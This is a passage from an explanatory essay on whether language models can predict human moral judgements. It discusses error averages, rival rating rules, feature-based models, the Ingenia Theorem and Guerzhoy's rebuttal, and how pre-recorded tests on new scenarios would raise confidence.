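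It is impressive that some link lasted for years, but statistical significance doesn't show that it was strong, and losing a dollar is very different from being hurt. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures the tendency to question a tempting first answer, were also less likely to minimize losses consistently in the written dilemmas but more likely to do so with real bonuses. The two studies used different sets of dilemmas, which may explain part of this reversal. Still, a model that had learned the relationship from written answers would have predicted the wrong direction for the real choices.

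People may also be poor at predicting how real stakes change behaviour. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) studied whether participants would hurt another person for money. They expected survey respondents to predict that real stakes would make people more reluctant to do harm, and expected an experiment to show the opposite. Bostyn and colleagues report that the participants were more willing to harm someone when the money and the pain were real. If a model has learned the common expectation from text, asking it directly how people would behave may not help.

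Written verdicts can still be worth predicting for their own sake. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang argued in another comment on the mouse experiment that few people face sacrificial choices, but many judge those who do. Bostyn and Roets largely agree. A researcher who studies how the public judges a surgeon or a general may need exactly the answers people give to a written case.

### How an average hides unfamiliar cases

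Even a researcher who only wants to predict survey answers can't assume that a model's average error applies to every new scenario. If a share *u* of the scenarios in a test is unfamiliar to the model, its average error is

$$\text{average error} = (1-u)\,e_{\text{familiar}} + u\,e_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

Suppose 95% of the scenarios are familiar, with an error of 0.3 points, and 5% are unfamiliar, with an error of 3 points. The average error is

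$$0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 3 = 0.435$$

That is a small average error for a nine-point scale, but the model is still off by 3 points on the unfamiliar scenarios. In a new study with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar scenarios, its average error would be 1.65 points.

The correlation would hide the problem too. Suppose the human item means have a standard deviation of 2.89, as they did for the 30 published acts. If the errors have these typical sizes and are unrelated to the human ratings, the correlation is about 0.97.

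A larger test helps only if it includes the right kinds of scenario. If a model made no serious error on 464 scenarios drawn at random from a collection, a researcher could be 95% confident that it would make a serious error on fewer than about 1 in 155 scenarios in that collection. This result doesn't limit the error rate on kinds of scenario that the collection doesn't contain, and researchers often turn to a model because they want to study something that earlier collections left out.

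### Two rules that agree on every published scenario

Two judges can also agree perfectly on a whole collection while following different rules. Suppose one judge rates an act -3 if the person meant to cause harm and 0 otherwise. The other rates it -3 if harm occurred and 0 otherwise. The published scenarios are all like the first two acts here:

| Act | Rated by intention | Rated by damage |
|---|---|---|
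| Cutting a rival's brakes, after which he crashes | -3 | -3 |
| Washing a neighbor's car | 0 | 0 |
| Cutting a rival's brakes, but he takes the bus | -3 | 0 |
| Fitting a brake part with a hidden defect, after which the driver crashes | 0 | -3 |

On a thousand scenarios like the first two, the judges' ratings would be identical, with a correlation of exactly 1. On the failed attempt and the accident, they would differ by 3 points. If people's ratings depend on intention and a model's depend on damage, the difference will not show up in scenarios where the intended and actual damage match, however many are tested.

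For any set of rated scenarios, two rules can agree on all of them and differ on the next one. This isn't a sufficient reason to distrust language models, because it applies equally to any prediction about unobserved cases, including a psychologist's prediction about people. Whether to trust a model on unrated scenarios depends on whether there is good reason to think that it follows the same rule as people, or one close enough to it.

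### Whether a few features are enough

Dillion and colleagues' suggestion that judgements depend on a few detectable features offers such a reason. The argument can be made precise. Suppose a rating depends on *k* features, each present (1) or absent (0), and each feature adds a fixed amount:

$$\text{rating} = a + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_k f_k$$

With ten features, this rule has only 11 unknown numbers: the starting value *a* and ten weights. If people and a model both follow a rule of this form, and their ratings match on enough scenarios that vary the features independently, all 11 numbers must be the same for both. They will then agree on every combination of the ten features, including those nobody has rated.

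If the effect of a feature can depend on one other feature, the 45 pairs bring the total to 56 unknown numbers, and 464 suitably varied scenarios would still be more than enough to estimate them. If any combination of features can have its own effect, there are 1,024 unknown numbers, and agreement on 464 scenarios would leave more than half of the combinations untested.

So the optimistic argument works only if people's judgements have a fairly simple structure, the model's judgements share that structure, and the rated scenarios vary the features separately. The published scenarios are weakest on the last condition, because intention, damage and a vulnerable victim so often occur together. The second condition is also doubtful, since models often weight features differently than people do and miss many interactions between them, and their results on reworded scenarios are mixed.

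The experiment with real shocks also casts some doubt on whether people's judgements are simple. Bostyn writes that some participants spared the person sitting alone because they thought pain was easier to bear in company. Others wanted fairness across the two rounds or didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim. A rule based on intention, damage and vulnerability would probably leave out the seating arrangement. But a one-sentence scenario has no seating arrangement unless the researcher mentions it, so a short list of features could work better for written cases than for real ones.

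### The claim that human behaviour can't be learned from data

A much more pessimistic argument comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim to prove that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from examples. They call this the Ingenia Theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer with ideal conditions for building such a system.

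The engineer can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit, that does better than guessing:

$$\Pr_{s \sim D}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in that situation. The fraction is the score that random guessing would get. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as the size of the situations, *n*, grows, but only about as fast as 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. She also needs only a modest chance of finding such a program. The theorem is therefore supposed to rule out even this low standard, not just a perfect copy of human behaviour.

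The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which earlier work had shown to be intractable. The solver is given pairs of an input and a single bit, 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some short, efficient program predicts the bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to tell which is true. If the engineer had a fast learning method, she could run it on the pairs and check whether the resulting program beat a coin flip. That would solve the intractable problem quickly, so, according to the argument, no such method can exist.

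Van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, apply the theorem to the proposal by Dillion and colleagues. They call AI systems "decoys" that cannot reliably approximate human behaviour, and conclude that using them in place of participants is bad science. But they allow in a footnote that such systems may predict human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks". Rating one-sentence descriptions of acts on a nine-point scale could be such a task, but it could also be much broader than it looks, since almost any situation can be described in a sentence or two.

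The main reply is that the proof concerns the wrong distribution. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, notes that *D* is introduced as the distribution of what people do in various situations, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour doesn't have to work on all of those, so it wouldn't necessarily solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

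Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with image labels to show that the proof has gone wrong. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also establish that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, which they have done for years. It would even rule out learning whether an image is darker or lighter than a fixed level of grey. A problem can be intractable in its worst cases even if many particular cases are easy.

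Someone could defend the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes some of those worst cases. People can follow complicated procedures, including ones that encrypt messages, and a learner couldn't predict an encrypted message without the secret key. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually carry out such procedures with pen and paper. Learning may become easier if the data include the written steps, and the problem that remains if someone deliberately removes them is of little interest. Moral judgements are also unlikely to depend on a secret key.

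The reply seems to succeed against the proof, but it doesn't show that human moral judgement is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. He points out that learning methods find some patterns more easily than others, and that these built-in tendencies can suit a particular problem well. Image-recognition networks, for example, have a structure that suits natural images. Whether language models have tendencies that suit moral judgement is an empirical question.

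The theorem and the optimistic argument therefore conflict less than they first appear to. According to a report on the Dutch site Neerlandistiek (2024) about a talk by van Rooij, the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The claim that a few features drive moral judgement is an additional assumption, though it is about people as well as models. If the claim is true, the worst cases in the proof are irrelevant to rating studies. Otherwise, a model might still do well on familiar scenarios and fail on others, but only experiments could show where it fails.

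Van Rooij and Guest make another objection that Guerzhoy's reply doesn't refute. They compare predictive models to tide tables, which people used long before anyone could explain the tides by the moon's gravity. A table may be enough for a researcher who needs only a prediction. But it covers only the places and dates that went into it, whereas an explanation can help with a harbour that nobody has measured. High agreement on published scenarios doesn't show whether a model is limited in the same way or can help with scenarios that nobody has rated.

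### Evidence that would raise confidence

The most useful evidence would come from new scenarios chosen because rival rules give different answers. Researchers would record the model's predictions before people rate the scenarios. The failed attempt and the accident with the brakes are examples. A familiar sentence with one word changed would also work, if the new sentence is clear and the change reverses most people's verdict.

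The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds. Let *F* be the hypothesis that a model tracks the features people care about, and *W* the hypothesis that it follows familiar wording. After a result, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{result})}{P(W \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(F)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid F)}{P(\text{result} \mid W)}$$

Both hypotheses predict a high correlation on published scenarios, so the last fraction is close to 1 and another such correlation barely changes the odds. Suppose that on a scenario chosen to distinguish the hypotheses, a model that tracks features matches people's verdict 80% of the time and one that follows wording matches it 20% of the time. A correct prediction then multiplies the odds by 4. Three in a row multiply them by 64, which would raise a researcher's confidence in *F* from 50% to about 98%.

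This works only if the three scenarios are independent. If one person writes them all in the same way, the model may get them all right for the same accidental reason. Other hypotheses may also fit the results. For example, the model may track damage but ignore intention, and detecting that would require different scenarios.

Recording the model's predictions before collecting human ratings rules out memorized ratings and stops researchers from adjusting the prompt until the answers match. Researchers would also have to use one version of the model throughout and have a separate group check beforehand that the sentences are clear.

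Researchers should then report the results separately for each kind of scenario and compare them with those of a simple rule, such as repeating the verdict on the original version. To be 95% confident that a model seriously misjudges fewer than 5% of scenarios of one kind, a researcher would need to test about 59 randomly chosen examples and find no serious errors. Testing that many is practical for failed attempts or accidents, but less so for every kind of scenario that might come up.

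Existing studies meet some of these conditions. GPT-4 predicted experimental results it could not have seen, but nobody had chosen the experiments to distinguish between rival rules. The 30 reworded pairs separated wording from meaning, but some of the sentences confused people.

Researchers could test predictions about behaviour by recording a model's forecast before staging a choice like the one with the mice. Such experiments can ethically involve only small harms, such as brief shocks and lost dollars. Predictions about what people would do in life-and-death situations will therefore be hard to test directly, however well a model predicts what people say about those situations.
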